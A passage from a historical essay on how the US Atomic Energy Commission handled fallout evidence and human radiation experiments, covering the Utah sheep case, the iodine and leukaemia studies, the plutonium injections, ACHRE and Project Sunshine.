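When government veterinarians arrived in June, the carcasses were gone, so they examined survivors with similar sores. Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, found radioactivity in the animals' organs and bone marrow and concluded that radiation had at least contributed to the deaths. Robert Thompsett, who ran a pet hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores matched those on cattle burned by fallout from the Trinity test.

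On 6 January 1954 the AEC announced that radioactivity had not caused the sheep deaths. The Public Health Service and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry agreed, while Utah's health department reviewed the report without endorsing it. The ranchers sued in 1955, and the government blamed drought, malnutrition and disease. At the 1956 trial Judge Christensen found the AEC negligent because it had neither warned the herders nor tried to find out where the sheep were. But he ruled against the ranchers because nearly all the experts testified that radiation could not have killed the animals. Two of the three who had once blamed radiation appeared to have changed their minds.

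Christensen did not know about an experiment at the Hanford plutonium works. By 1952 a researcher there named Bustad had fed pregnant ewes iodine-131 in doses of 135 or 240 microcuries a day (a microcurie is 37,000 atomic decays a second). Their lambs resembled those that Monroe Holmes, a Public Health Service veterinarian, described in Utah in 1953.

| | Hanford lambs | Utah lambs |
|---|---|---|
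| Stillbirths | Four of nine in the higher-dose group | Most |
| Size | About 2 kg in the higher-dose group, against more than 4 kg in other groups | About half normal |
| Strength | Only one of six in the lower-dose group could stand and nurse unaided | Weak, and slow to get up |
| Ewes' milk | Too little in the higher-dose group | Little or none |

In its 1954 report, the AEC cited this study only in footnotes and told the ranchers that their sheep showed none of the radiation damage seen in the experimental animals. Bustad later explained that the AEC had asked him to address only premature lambing. But only about 20 of the ranchers' lambs were premature, while more than 2,300 died after a full-term pregnancy. He published the complete results in 1957, a year after the trial.

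Underfed ewes also produce small, weak lambs, so the resemblance is not proof. The government's lawyers argued in 1982 that the comparison ignored how much iodine each group had taken in. The objection is reasonable, but the ranchers' lawyers should have had the chance to answer it in 1956.

The government also tried to get witnesses to change their opinions. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian helping to prepare the defence, wrote to Veenstra in March 1955, "I've been wondering if you might not have changed your mind". In May he sent Thompsett a model letter withdrawing his original opinion, which Thompsett signed with minor changes. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the report, the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". Christensen called the answer evasive, and also untrue because Veenstra had not really changed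 his view.

Veenstra's position was less firm than that suggests. In an unsent letter, he gave detailed reasons for doubting the AEC but added that Trum's colleagues at Oak Ridge seemed to have far more samples than he did and were probably more realistic. He asked to see their data before making any official statement. Some of what Christensen called pressure may therefore have been ordinary scientific persuasion, but drafting a witness's retraction for him went beyond that.

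In 1982 Christensen ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court, meaning that it had corrupted the trial itself. He ordered a new trial, though he found no conspiracy "in high places" and no motive beyond protecting the tests. An appeals court reversed him in 1983, and the case was never reopened. According to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990), a House committee later removed payments for sheep from the bill that compensated people harmed by fallout.

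No court has settled what killed the sheep. At the first trial, the government claimed that no herd could have received more than 5 r. One of its radiation mapmakers had asked for a reading of 10 r to be changed to 5, while admitting that there were "readings to confirm either figure". But Veenstra thought the dose from outside the body was negligible and worried about what the sheep had swallowed. Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst who reviewed the case for Congress, estimated that their guts had received 1,500 to 6,000 rad and concluded that fallout had clearly caused deaths. Two other scientists applied his general method with different assumptions and got results that favoured the government.

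The argument over the cause was thus honest, at least by 1982, but officials had handled the Hanford study dishonestly. A House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the AEC "knowingly disregarded and suppressed evidence" about the sheep, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*. No finding of fraud stands after the appeals court's decision, but Trum's letters and the footnoted study are good evidence that officials kept an important result out of a trial.

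### Harold Knapp and the milk

Twenty years before he studied the sheep, Knapp worked in the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch. In the summer of 1962, monitors had measured gamma radiation near pastures and iodine-131 in local milk after several Nevada tests. Knapp realized he could use the ratio between the two to estimate the iodine in milk after earlier tests, when monitors had recorded only gamma radiation.

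Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, started from the gamma dose rate in the open 24 hours after a shot, *r*₀, in milliroentgens an hour. He found that

peak iodine-131 in milk ≈ 25,000 *r*₀ to 100,000 *r*₀ picocuries per litre

infant's thyroid dose ≈ 3.6 *r*₀ to 18 *r*₀ rad

A picocurie is a millionth of a microcurie. The second formula assumes that the infant drinks a litre a day and has a two-gram thyroid that absorbs 30 per cent of the iodine.

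Thirty-six hours after shot Harry in 1953, monitors recorded 16 milliroentgens an hour in the area that supplied St. George with milk. From this reading, Knapp calculated an *r*₀ of 27 and estimated the infants' thyroid dose at 76 to 380 rad. His own formula gives roughly 97 to 486 rad, so he seems to have made a mistake. He later estimated the dose at 120 to 440 rad. He also calculated that a one-year-old's thyroid could receive 50 to 250 times as much radiation from milk as from external gamma rays.

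In 1962 monitors were still missing much of the iodine in milk. After the Small Boy test that July, the highest level they measured in milk was 9,000 picocuries a litre. Knapp had evidence that milk in some rural areas east of Salt Lake City had reached 200,000 or more. He recommended that the AEC list every family cow and dairy herd within 150 miles of the test site, and tell owners about iodine in their milk whenever *r*₀ passed 0.2.

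Knapp's colleagues were slow to accept this. In *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*, Knapp (1962) had already sent the head of his division a first report on radioactive iodine, for official use only. He completed a longer version on 1 June 1963, and within two weeks Gordon Dunning, by then deputy director of the AEC's safety division, wrote a critique of it. In *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*, Dunning's superior, Woodruff (1963), endorsed every word of the critique. Knapp (1963) replied to both men in a letter of 27 June from his new job at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. He sent copies to a special committee of five scientists reviewing his paper.

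Knapp's estimates were open to much criticism. After the Small Boy test, the ratio of iodine in milk to gamma radiation was almost four times as high at Caliente as at Alamo, both in Nevada, and nobody knew which town St. George had resembled in 1953. But other estimates supported him. A citizens' group in St. Louis put the St. George doses at 100 to 700 rad, and a scientist using a cruder method calculated 68 rad, give or take a factor of four. The estimate in the AEC's own 1966 study was 120 rad, the bottom of Knapp's revised range.

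Congress printed all 161 pages of Knapp's June report that summer, in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963), and *Nature* published a short version in May 1964. So his findings met a hostile review and were delayed about eleven months from his first report, but they were not suppressed. The delay did little harm to children because atmospheric testing in Nevada had ended in July 1962, though a delay of that length ten years earlier would have lasted through a whole test series.

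### Edward Weiss and the leukaemia deaths

Edward Weiss of the Public Health Service looked for harm in death certificates instead of dose readings. He collected every certificate from Washington and Iron counties that named leukaemia. The two counties include St. George and Cedar City and had about 20,000 people. Doctors then checked the diagnoses against medical records. His 1965 paper, *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah, 1950-1964*, reported 28 deaths in fifteen years, where national rates predicted about 19. Three of the 28 diagnoses were doubtful. If the counties' true rate had matched the national one, there would have been about a 3.5 per cent chance of at least 28 deaths.

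Weiss was most interested in a cluster of seven people who fell ill in 1959 and 1960. He wrote that he had no evidence connecting them with fallout apart from their long residence in the area.

AEC staff replied with eleven objections in *Comments on "Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah"*. The most important was a calculation. They used a risk estimate by the geneticist Edward Lewis of one extra leukaemia case a year for every million people who each receive one rad. If all 21,000 residents had received 5 rad at the start of the period, the expected number of extra cases over fifteen years would be

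21,000 × 5 × 15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.6

Weiss had found nine extra deaths, far more than the AEC staff's estimate. Either most of these deaths had another cause, or the dose or the risk was much higher than the staff assumed. The staff had counted only gamma radiation from outside the body.

The staff were also right that the six deaths in 1959 could have been chance, which Weiss had thought unlikely. With an average of two deaths a year, the probability of six or more in a given year is under 2 per cent, but the probability of at least one such year in fifteen is about 22 per cent. More than a third of the excess was also chronic lymphatic leukaemia, which nobody had linked to radiation. The staff had a weaker answer for the deaths among children. Five people under 20 had died of acute lymphatic leukaemia, compared with the 1.5 expected from Brooklyn figures. In 1979 the epidemiologist Joseph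 Lyon and his colleagues reported an excess of childhood leukaemia deaths in the same part of Utah.

The AEC had real scientific objections, but its officials also had publicity in mind. Besides Weiss's paper, they faced a Public Health Service plan to examine the thyroids, teeth and eyes of about 2,000 Utah schoolchildren. Dunning (1965), in *PHS Studies in Utah*, told a senior AEC manager that trying to stop the Service "might do more harm than good to the Commission". He hoped that a more formal statement of the studies' weaknesses might avert "a potential fallout scare". Yet in an unsent draft letter to Weiss, he supported the thyroid examinations, partly because of public allegations about thyroid cancer. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) then assured the Surgeon General that it favoured health studies in southern Utah, but warned that they might not give clear results. It sensibly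 asked how much leukaemia rates varied among other groups of 20,000 people.

Weiss dated his leukaemia report 14 September 1965. The Public Health Service did not publish it, and it reached a wide public only at the end of the 1970s. AEC officials plainly disliked the report, but none of these papers contains an order to withhold it. The Service did release some findings from its Utah studies, giving Congress preliminary results in June 1965. *Surgically Treated Thyroid Disease Among Young People in Utah, 1943-1962*, by Weiss, Olsen and colleagues, was published too, and it reported an apparent rise in thyroid cancer among people in their twenties. The evidence on the leukaemia report therefore supports a hostile review and a very long delay, but it does not prove suppression, which remains possible.

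Politics also affected what the Public Health Service could tell people. According to its *Utah-Nevada Population Study*, the White House had cleared all the Service's press releases on fallout since 1962, and the AEC received advance copies for comment. In September 1965 the Service's doctors examined about 2,200 children in Washington County and agreed that 17 had thyroid nodules that needed investigation and might be cancerous. The Service told the parents only that their children needed more tests. It also hesitated over biopsies on so many children, citing national policy as well as the children's health. Saying little could spare parents needless worry, since most such nodules are harmless, but it meant they had to decide about further tests without knowing what the doctors were looking for.

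### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and biophysicist, had sat on the committee that reviewed Knapp's paper in 1963. By 1969 he was in a public fight of his own. He and Arthur Tamplin worked at Livermore, an AEC-funded weapons laboratory, and had shifted their attention from bomb fallout to the radiation the government would allow from nuclear power.

The federal guideline allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rad a year. In *Low dose radiation and cancer*, first presented at a conference in October 1969, Gofman and Tamplin (1970) argued that the limit should be ten times lower. They estimated that if every American received 0.17 rad a year, cancer deaths would rise by about a tenth, or 32,000 a year. That dose adds up to about 5 rad over thirty years, so the estimate amounts to a 2 per cent increase in cancer deaths for each rad.

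The AEC rejected the claim that the standard was inadequate and set out its position in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The estimate was weak because it described a country in which everyone received the maximum dose, which no reactor programme was close to causing. But it was fair to ask what would happen at the limit, because a limit is the most that regulators will allow.

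Their argument had quick effects. In February 1970 Surgeon General Steinfeld asked the Federal Radiation Council's staff to start the review of radiation evidence that its chairman had recommended after the two men testified (Steinfeld, 1970). In *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Calabrese credits Gofman's Senate testimony with the creation of a National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation risk. In 1972 that committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received it, which was well below Gofman and Tamplin's figure.

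What happened to Gofman's and Tamplin's jobs is harder to establish. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic account, reports that the AEC cut the funding for twelve of Tamplin's thirteen staff in 1972 and later threatened Gofman's $250,000 for cancer research. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute to replace the money, was turned down, and resigned. Earlier, in September 1970, the AEC's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine heard that two officials had investigated complaints of retaliation at the request of Congress.

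The AEC had another possible reason for the cuts. It was reducing Plowshare, its programme for the peaceful use of nuclear explosions, and John Totter, who ran its biology division, told the same committee that Livermore's biomedical work needed a complete review. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* cites Totter's account as a conflicting view of Gofman's quarrels with the agency. Retaliation is plausible but unproven. Nobody suppressed the science. Gofman and Tamplin published it, testified about it and forced an official review.

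### Measurements that nobody can make later

Christensen could still judge the importance of the Hanford lamb study when he read it in 1982, thirty years late, but he could not order an examination of the dead sheep. Investigators had tested very few bone and tissue samples, as Veenstra complained in 1955, and no more can be taken. Lyon could study Utah's death certificates in the 1970s because the state had kept them. But nobody had measured iodine-131 in St. George's milk in May 1953, so Knapp's highest estimate was several times his lowest, and no later scientist can say what dose a particular child received.

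The AEC had a great deal of control over which measurements were made. It knew when and where each bomb would explode, while independent scientists often did not. Robert Pendleton of the University of Utah took his own measurements of fallout and milk in 1962. Knapp thought Pendleton's results would have been more useful if the AEC had given university scientists more notice of its tests and let them calibrate their instruments against the official standards. The agency had been giving film manufacturers such notice since the early 1950s.

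Funding cuts can prevent studies that no one has forbidden. A young researcher at Livermore who watched Tamplin lose his staff had a reason to choose another subject, whether or not the AEC meant the cuts as a punishment. A study that was never started would leave no records for a later inquiry to release.

This matters for consent because a duty to disclose covers only what someone knows, and an agency that controls funding, dose data and publication also influences how much is known. If the AEC had opened all its files to a mother in St. George in the summer of 1953, she would have found gamma radiation readings from the streets and a study of lambs in Washington State, but not her child's dose from milk, because nobody had measured it.

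## Why were human radiation experiments kept secret?

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the government injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, so in their case the government knew the dose. The AEC inherited the reports on these injections when it took over the wartime bomb programme in January 1947, and it decided to keep them secret. In the AEC's internal papers from that year, officials worried much more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about foreign enemies.

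Many of those papers became public through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). In January 1994, President Clinton appointed thirteen experts and one representative of the public to the committee. Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, credits the journalist Eileen Welsome with prompting the appointments by naming the plutonium patients in a newspaper series.

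The injections were not typical, but they left the clearest record of how officials decided what to hide. ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers, which probably did adults no physical harm, and the vast majority were not secret. The AEC advertised its programme for supplying radioactive isotopes to medical researchers.

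### The plutonium injections

Workers in the bomb plants could breathe in plutonium dust, and doctors could not directly measure how much stayed in the body, only how much came out. According to the Nuclear Museum, the injections were meant to show how to estimate the amount still inside a person from the amount excreted. That required people who had received a known quantity. For example, if a patient passed 0.01 per cent of the injected plutonium in one day's urine, doctors could multiply the plutonium in a worker's daily urine, at the same stage after an accident, by 10,000 to estimate how much he had taken in.

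The patients injected with plutonium were in hospitals in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco, and nobody expected the injections to benefit them. The results did help other people by becoming the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures. *Remedies for Human Subjects of Cold War Research* (1996) reports that Manhattan Project researchers also injected five people with polonium and six with uranium, and that a later group injected eleven more with uranium between 1953 and 1957.

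During the war, an obvious reason for secrecy was that the existence of plutonium was itself secret. In an April 1945 letter that ACHRE cites, Wright Langham of Los Alamos referred to the first injection only as "the 49 experiment". But the government publicly described plutonium soon after the bombing of Nagasaki, so that reason had largely gone by 1947.

### The paper trail of 1947

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended declassifying a report on two patients in Chicago. He thought the official guide already allowed everything the report would reveal. The AEC soon overruled him, as ACHRE recounts in *The AEC's Reaction*.

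On 28 February 1947, an AEC declassification officer wrote that a report on injecting people with plutonium appeared to be "the most dangerous". It named the places and gave the autopsy findings, all in a "coldly scientific manner". The officer thought the doctors had probably obtained consent, but found no statement to that effect. The officer warned that without the necessary documents, the researchers and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".

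ACHRE could not tell why the officer thought consent likely. It may have been an honest guess, and one of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that the patients had given some kind of oral consent. The officer may also have written the statement for the file in case someone sued. Either way, the AEC had no record of consent.

On 19 March Major Brundage, who headed the AEC's medical division, agreed with the public relations staff that releasing the report would be unwise, mainly for legal reasons. He added that laboratories outside the AEC did not need the report because they could not get plutonium. The AEC restricted the report again on 31 March.

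In a memo of 17 April, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned the decision about one report into a general rule. He told H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification, to release nothing on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and said that documents on such work should be classified secret. Deseret News, which quoted the memo after ACHRE released it, pointed out that officials had said for decades that they kept such secrets only for national security.

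Reviewers at first applied the rule so broadly that they counted routine checks on plant workers as human experiments. In ACHRE's *Footnotes* to its chapter on secrecy, Fidler records that a Colonel Cooney narrowed the rule in May to cases where someone had deliberately put material into a person's body. Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, was still protesting in February 1948 that one of his chapters contained no human experimentation, unless measuring a man's height counted.

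Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. They did not object to every paper. In 1948 the insurance branch thought one report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, but could not say that publishing it would unfairly damage the AEC.

In September 1947, Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed leaving medical papers unclassified only if, among other conditions, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or claims against the agency. He also proposed making any document about known public health hazards confidential. This was a draft, and it does not show that the AEC adopted the wording or applied it to fallout in the 1950s.

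In July 1947 a declassification officer at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago told the AEC that the laboratory's medical and biological directors saw no threat to the national interest in releasing the plutonium reports. The AEC refused because the doctors had not given the material "for therapeutic reasons", which is an objection to the experiment and unrelated to what an enemy could learn. ACHRE allowed for a more charitable explanation, that some officials may have thought public hostility to the weapons programme could itself endanger national security. That is plausible for an agency a few months old, but the AEC's reason for refusing counts against it.

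### A consent rule that few people saw

The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, was setting rules for future experiments during the same months. In an April 1947 letter, he required some expectation that the substance might help the patient. He also required at least two doctors to certify in writing that the patient had received an explanation, understood it and was willing. On 5 November, less than three months after the judgment that contained the Nuremberg Code, Wilson repeated these conditions and asked for "informed consent in writing". The phrase "informed consent" did not appear in an American court case until about ten years later.

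This was a demanding standard for 1947, when doctors commonly used patients in research without telling them. But officials also used it to decide which of the old secret experiments they could declassify. If an experiment hadn't met the conditions, the AEC had to keep the report secret.

Seventeen of the 18 plutonium injections took place before Wilson's letters, and according to ACHRE all seventeen broke both conditions. So the AEC kept secret the records of the patients with the strongest grounds for complaint, while the experiments it declassified were all ones that had followed the rules.

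A ban on publication can be a fair way to enforce ethics, since researchers want credit for their work. Medical journals today refuse papers on research that lacked proper consent. But a ban deters only researchers who know about it, and the AEC evidently sent its 1947 requirements to very few. Some of the patients lived for decades, and the AEC could have told them or their families what had happened while still withholding the reports from journals.

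In 1950 Langham and the Rochester doctors wrote a full account of the injections. Shields Warren, the AEC's medical director, approved it for limited circulation as a confidential document. The public could not get it until 1971, when the AEC downgraded it at the urging of the scientist Patricia Durbin. A worker could therefore spend twenty years under safety limits derived from the injections without being able to find out where the limits came from.

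The Defense Department did something similar in 1953, when Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson (not the AEC's Wilson) issued requirements for consent in military experiments in a secret memorandum.

### Concealment without classification

In 1951 a presidential order limited classification to matters of national security. By then the government seldom classified medical experiments on people. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission's medical advisers reported that less than five per cent of its medical programme was classified.

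Officials still restricted publicity informally. Early in 1951, the Air Force's surgeon general sent a medical school the conclusions of a review of the effects of whole-body radiation, explaining that they were not classified but should not receive "general publicity". The following year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted published articles from chemical and biological weapons research to show no sign of a military connection.

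The AEC also sometimes denied that it experimented on people. In April 1953 its Argonne laboratory wrote to a member of the public, "We do not conduct experiments on human beings." Yet the agency's isotope division was publicising such research at the time. In the *Conclusion* to its chapter on secrecy, ACHRE said it could not explain these denials, though it found other deceptions easier to explain. Some researchers gave people incomplete information to avoid alarming them, and others used cover stories that they considered partly true.

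### Project Sunshine

The best-documented cover story was for Project Sunshine, the AEC's secret survey of strontium-90 from fallout. The scientists wanted to know how many bombs the world could explode before the strontium in people's bones became dangerous. They particularly needed the bones of infants. Most of an adult's skeleton in 1953 had formed before there was much fallout, but a baby's had formed within the past few months, so it showed recent exposure.

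A 1953 report by the Rand Corporation, which advised the Air Force, set out a modest first plan. It proposed collecting 72 samples of bone and teeth, twelve from each of six places, including the Utah–Idaho region, Boston, England and Japan. In each place, four of the samples would come from children under ten.

Because the project was secret, AEC staff could not say why they wanted the bones, so they gave doctors and hospitals a different reason. In December 1953 Bugher, the AEC's senior medical official, sent the Rockefeller Foundation a letter it could use to explain the collection, and asked for help getting specimens from South America. Another AEC scientist turned to his father's contacts in India. According to Deseret News' *Skulduggery used to collect human tissue for fallout tests*, AEC staff used the cover story to get samples from 20 foreign countries and several American states.

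One of the infants was stillborn in Utah and tested in February 1954. Its bones contained 36 per cent more strontium-90 than the average for 55 stillborn infants in Chicago. We can learn almost nothing about Utah as a whole from a single case, but it would have been a good reason to test more infants there and to tell local doctors.

By January 1955 the scientists were short of samples. At a secret meeting on 18 January, Libby, who had once argued for studying strontium openly, complained of "great gaps" in the data and said that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. *In 1950's U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995) quotes the transcript and reports that commissioners knew the legal and ethical grounds were dubious. Libby was presumably making a grim joke, but secrecy had worsened a real shortage because, as the Houston Press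 explains, scientists on a classified study could not openly ask for human remains.

J. Laurence Kulp, who ran the Columbia University part of the project, defended it in a 1995 letter to ACHRE. As far as he remembered, his group had obtained all its bones legally, from medical school cadavers, morgues and amputations. In Houston the law allowed scientists to use unclaimed bodies for any purpose. The bones would have been burned anyway, and he could not see how measuring strontium in the ash raised a moral issue. He also thought the results had provided the scientific basis for the test ban treaty.

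Kulp was right that the survey itself injured nobody, but his defence is weaker on consent. The relatives of an unclaimed body may be poor or hard to find, so their absence does not mean they would have agreed. He also did not answer the objection to the cover story, which deprived doctors of the chance to refuse. GAO's *Information on DOE's Human Tissue Analysis Work* (1995), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, covers 59 studies of more than 15,000 people, many of them dead. Family members had often not given consent. The largest study collected nearly 9,000 bone samples.

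The cover story is hard to explain on security grounds. ACHRE found that officials in the early 1950s explicitly discussed public relations when they decided to keep the tissue sampling secret. It had much more trouble finding a national security argument from the time, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct one in 1995. The AEC declassified much of the project in the mid-1950s, and Kulp's group published its results in *Science* in February 1957. From the end of 1958, a citizens' group in St. Louis openly asked parents for their children's baby teeth and received tens of thousands, so openness need not have ended the research.

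The military ran a similar operation near the Nevada tests. During the 1955 series, researchers collected animal milk and human urine downwind and called the work "nutritional studies", according to Deseret News. In November the Army's Walter Reed institute reported on radioactive iodine and strontium in urine. This is another reason to doubt that officials were still unaware of iodine in 1957, although the AEC's booklet writers may not have read the Army's report.

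Secrecy about fallout could also have mixed motives. On 16 February 1955, the day after the AEC published its report on the fallout from Bravo, Libby wrote to the agency's congressional oversight committee that a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific would be secret. There was a good reason to protect the results, which could reveal something about the weapons. But he wanted the survey itself secret to avoid reviving Japanese fears about fish and to keep unfriendly countries from embarrassing the United States.

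### What ACHRE concluded

ACHRE accepted that governments need some secrets. In the *Introduction* to its chapter on secrecy, the committee proposed to judge secrecy by whether people knew the rules, whether the rules were reasonable, and whether officials followed them. The AEC failed this test badly in 1947. Its officials claimed in public to limit secrecy to matters of national security, but they kept experiments secret to protect the agency from lawsuits and criticism.

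The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments suggested that the greatest harm from the experiments and secret releases may have been the distrust they left behind. That is easier to believe of the tracer studies than of the uranium miners, whose deaths were a greater harm to them and their families than distrust. The committee reported that several hundred miners had died of lung cancer after working in badly ventilated mines, and that the government had neither required ventilation nor adequately warned them.

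The evidence on motives is incomplete. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* reports that the Department of Energy found only fragments of the files of the insurance and declassification branches, which had reviewed the experiments. Staff had purged the files of the AEC's intelligence division in the 1970s and as late as 1989. Most of the losses were probably routine, but the missing papers could have contained stronger security arguments for secrecy than the ones that survive, or worse evidence of concealment.

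### What the government accepted

In its final report, in October 1995, ACHRE made 18 recommendations. It called for a personal apology and money for subjects, or their next of kin, where the government had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability and so prevented them from seeking redress. It recommended the same for people physically injured by experiments that offered them no medical benefit or in which doctors had passed off a controversial procedure as standard.

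The rules in force in 1995 still let the government waive consent in some secret research. ACHRE wanted all future secret research to require informed consent from every subject, with no exemptions. A panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances would have to approve each study. A similar panel would review secret releases of hazardous substances into the environment, and officials would have to keep records so that the public could eventually learn what had happened.

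The Clinton administration published its full response in the Department of Energy's *Building public trust* (1997). Clinton had already created a national bioethics commission, and in March 1997 he directed agencies to stop waiving consent in classified research on people. The Department of Energy's *Openness in Government* reports that the administration agreed to move important collections of records to the National Archives and publish guides to the rest. An April 1995 order required agencies to declassify most older records of historical value automatically within five years, but it did not cover atomic energy information, which the Department of Energy was reviewing separately.

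The Clinton administration rejected part of an ACHRE proposal, which would have required agencies to keep every notice recording the destruction of documents. ACHRE wanted the notices kept because it had often been unable to tell whether a missing file had been destroyed or lost. Officials replied that there were far too many. Instead, Clinton ordered agencies to keep records of classified human experiments permanently. This was a reasonable compromise for future experiments, but only if officials correctly label them as experiments on people, a label AEC staff had been arguing about since 1947.

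The lawsuit that the declassification officer feared came in June 1995, 48 years after that memo, when a case over the plutonium injections began against the University of Rochester.

### Whom the committee blamed

Critics thought that ACHRE had judged individuals too gently. The committee found officials and researchers blameworthy for failing to protect people used in research that could not help them. It was more lenient where patients might have benefited, and it mostly condemned policies and practices without judging particular doctors.

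The committee was cautious partly because it judged the past by three standards: basic ethical principles that apply at any time, the government's own policies, and the professional ethics of the period. A doctor could violate the first standard while following his colleagues' ordinary practice, which lessens the blame even if it does not excuse the act. In most cases the committee also had only fragments of evidence. It usually could not identify the subjects or their doses, let alone establish what a doctor had said to a patient fifty years earlier.

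The 1947 papers make leniency more reasonable towards doctors who never received Wilson's letters, unless those doctors knew that their patients had not agreed, but less reasonable towards the AEC's senior staff, who had written down the correct standard and then used it to decide what to conceal. The staff also could not easily plead national security. According to the American Institute of Physics summary *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), ACHRE concluded that security needs would not have prevented doctors from getting basic voluntary consent. A doctor could have told a patient that an injection was radioactive, experimental and of no benefit to him without revealing weapons secrets.

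### How an experiment differs from fallout

Cooney's definition of May 1947 contains the main distinction, between human experiments and fallout. In an experiment, someone deliberately puts material into a chosen person to see what the body does with it, whereas fallout was a by-product of testing bombs. The government's other radiation programmes range between the two.

| Activity | Purpose | Who could have agreed or refused | What secrecy or silence prevented |
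|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | To measure how the body excretes plutonium | Each patient | Refusing, and later suing |
| Secret releases of radiation | To test weapons and equipment, or how radiation spreads | Nearby communities, but not easily each resident | Objecting, taking precautions and later learning the dose |
| Uranium mining | To supply the weapons programme | Each miner | Leaving the job or demanding ventilation |
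| Nevada tests | To develop weapons | Nearby communities, but not easily each resident | Taking precautions against fallout |
| Project Sunshine | To measure strontium from fallout | Relatives of the dead | Refusing to give the bones |

The injections were the simplest case, because a doctor could have asked the patient, and if the patient refused, the government would have lost one set of measurements. The lack of consent is therefore harder to excuse than it was for fallout, where a single refusal could have stopped a test. The memos about the injections are only indirect evidence of why the AEC reassured people in Utah, both because of this difference and because different officials made the decisions about Utah some years later.

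Project Sunshine is closer to the Nevada case. The scientists who collected the bones had not exposed anyone to fallout, so they did not need consent for the exposure. But they were measuring a risk that other parts of the government were still imposing, and parents had an interest in learning the results while they could still act on them.

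## Did the AEC's double mandate cause the secrecy?

Congress made the AEC responsible both for exploding bombs and for protecting people from them, and critics have often blamed the secrecy on this conflict of interest. The conflict probably made the secrecy worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. After 1959, other agencies took over part of the job of judging fallout and announcing the results, and official statements changed very little.

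### The duties Congress set

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress made defence the AEC's "paramount objective". The agency could develop and test weapons as long as the president consented at least once a year. It also had to arrange for the protection of health, but Congress let the agency decide what protection was needed.

The AEC also decided what to keep secret. "Restricted data" meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, except what the agency determined it could publish without harming defence. Someone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would injure the United States could go to prison for ten years, and a spy could face execution. Yet Congress told the AEC to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas, and the agency could have published any fallout reading by determining that publication would not harm defence.

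In 1954 Congress rewrote the law, declaring atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". The AEC now had to encourage private companies to build reactors, and it also had to regulate them. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, therefore count three main duties: running the weapons program, promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating it.

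For families downwind, the AEC's main conflict was between testing bombs and protecting health. Critics of the agency's "double mandate" usually mean a different conflict, between promoting and regulating reactors. That one hardly existed in May 1953, when fallout from Harry reached St. George, because there was no private reactor industry to promote.

### One chain of command at the test site

According to the appeals court that reversed Jenkins, the AEC adopted an operations plan, a safety plan and a public information plan for each test series, then appointed a Test Manager to carry them out. He could postpone a shot for bad weather. A Radiological Safety Officer ran the monitoring and a Test Information Officer dealt with the public. Both worked under the Test Manager, so the two officials who might have raised an alarm answered to the man responsible for conducting the tests.

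Health agency staff were already part of this arrangement. Frank Butrico, the monitor at St. George, worked for the Public Health Service, but he waited for instructions from the test site before anyone warned the town. Who could authorise a warning mattered more than which agency employed him.

The AEC also set the exposure guides for residents, although it had outside advice. The National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP), an independent group of experts, recommended limits for workers. Its members included AEC representatives, and it took some AEC money for travel, but it resisted when the AEC asked to check one of its X-ray handbooks for secrets.

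Independence did not make the NCRP stricter. In 1953 its international counterpart recommended that large populations receive no more than a tenth of the workers' limit, or about 1.6 r a year. The NCRP accepted that figure only for minors, because it did not want to appear to have separate standards for workers and the public. The AEC's own guide for residents, 3.9 r a year, was looser than the international figure but tighter than anything the NCRP then proposed for adults.

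### Oversight by the Joint Committee

In 1946 Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. Its members could see secret papers, so they could challenge the agency in a way that newspapers and state health departments could not.

In March 1959 the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, released two letters about fallout. In the first, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department had told the committee that fallout in the stratosphere came down in about two years, whereas the AEC had been estimating seven, and that more strontium-90 was reaching the ground in the United States than anywhere else. In the second, Libby replied for the AEC that he got four years from the same data. Both letters had been classified. The Defense Department deleted some passages from Loper's letter and declassified the rest, but Loper still asked Anderson to keep it confidential.

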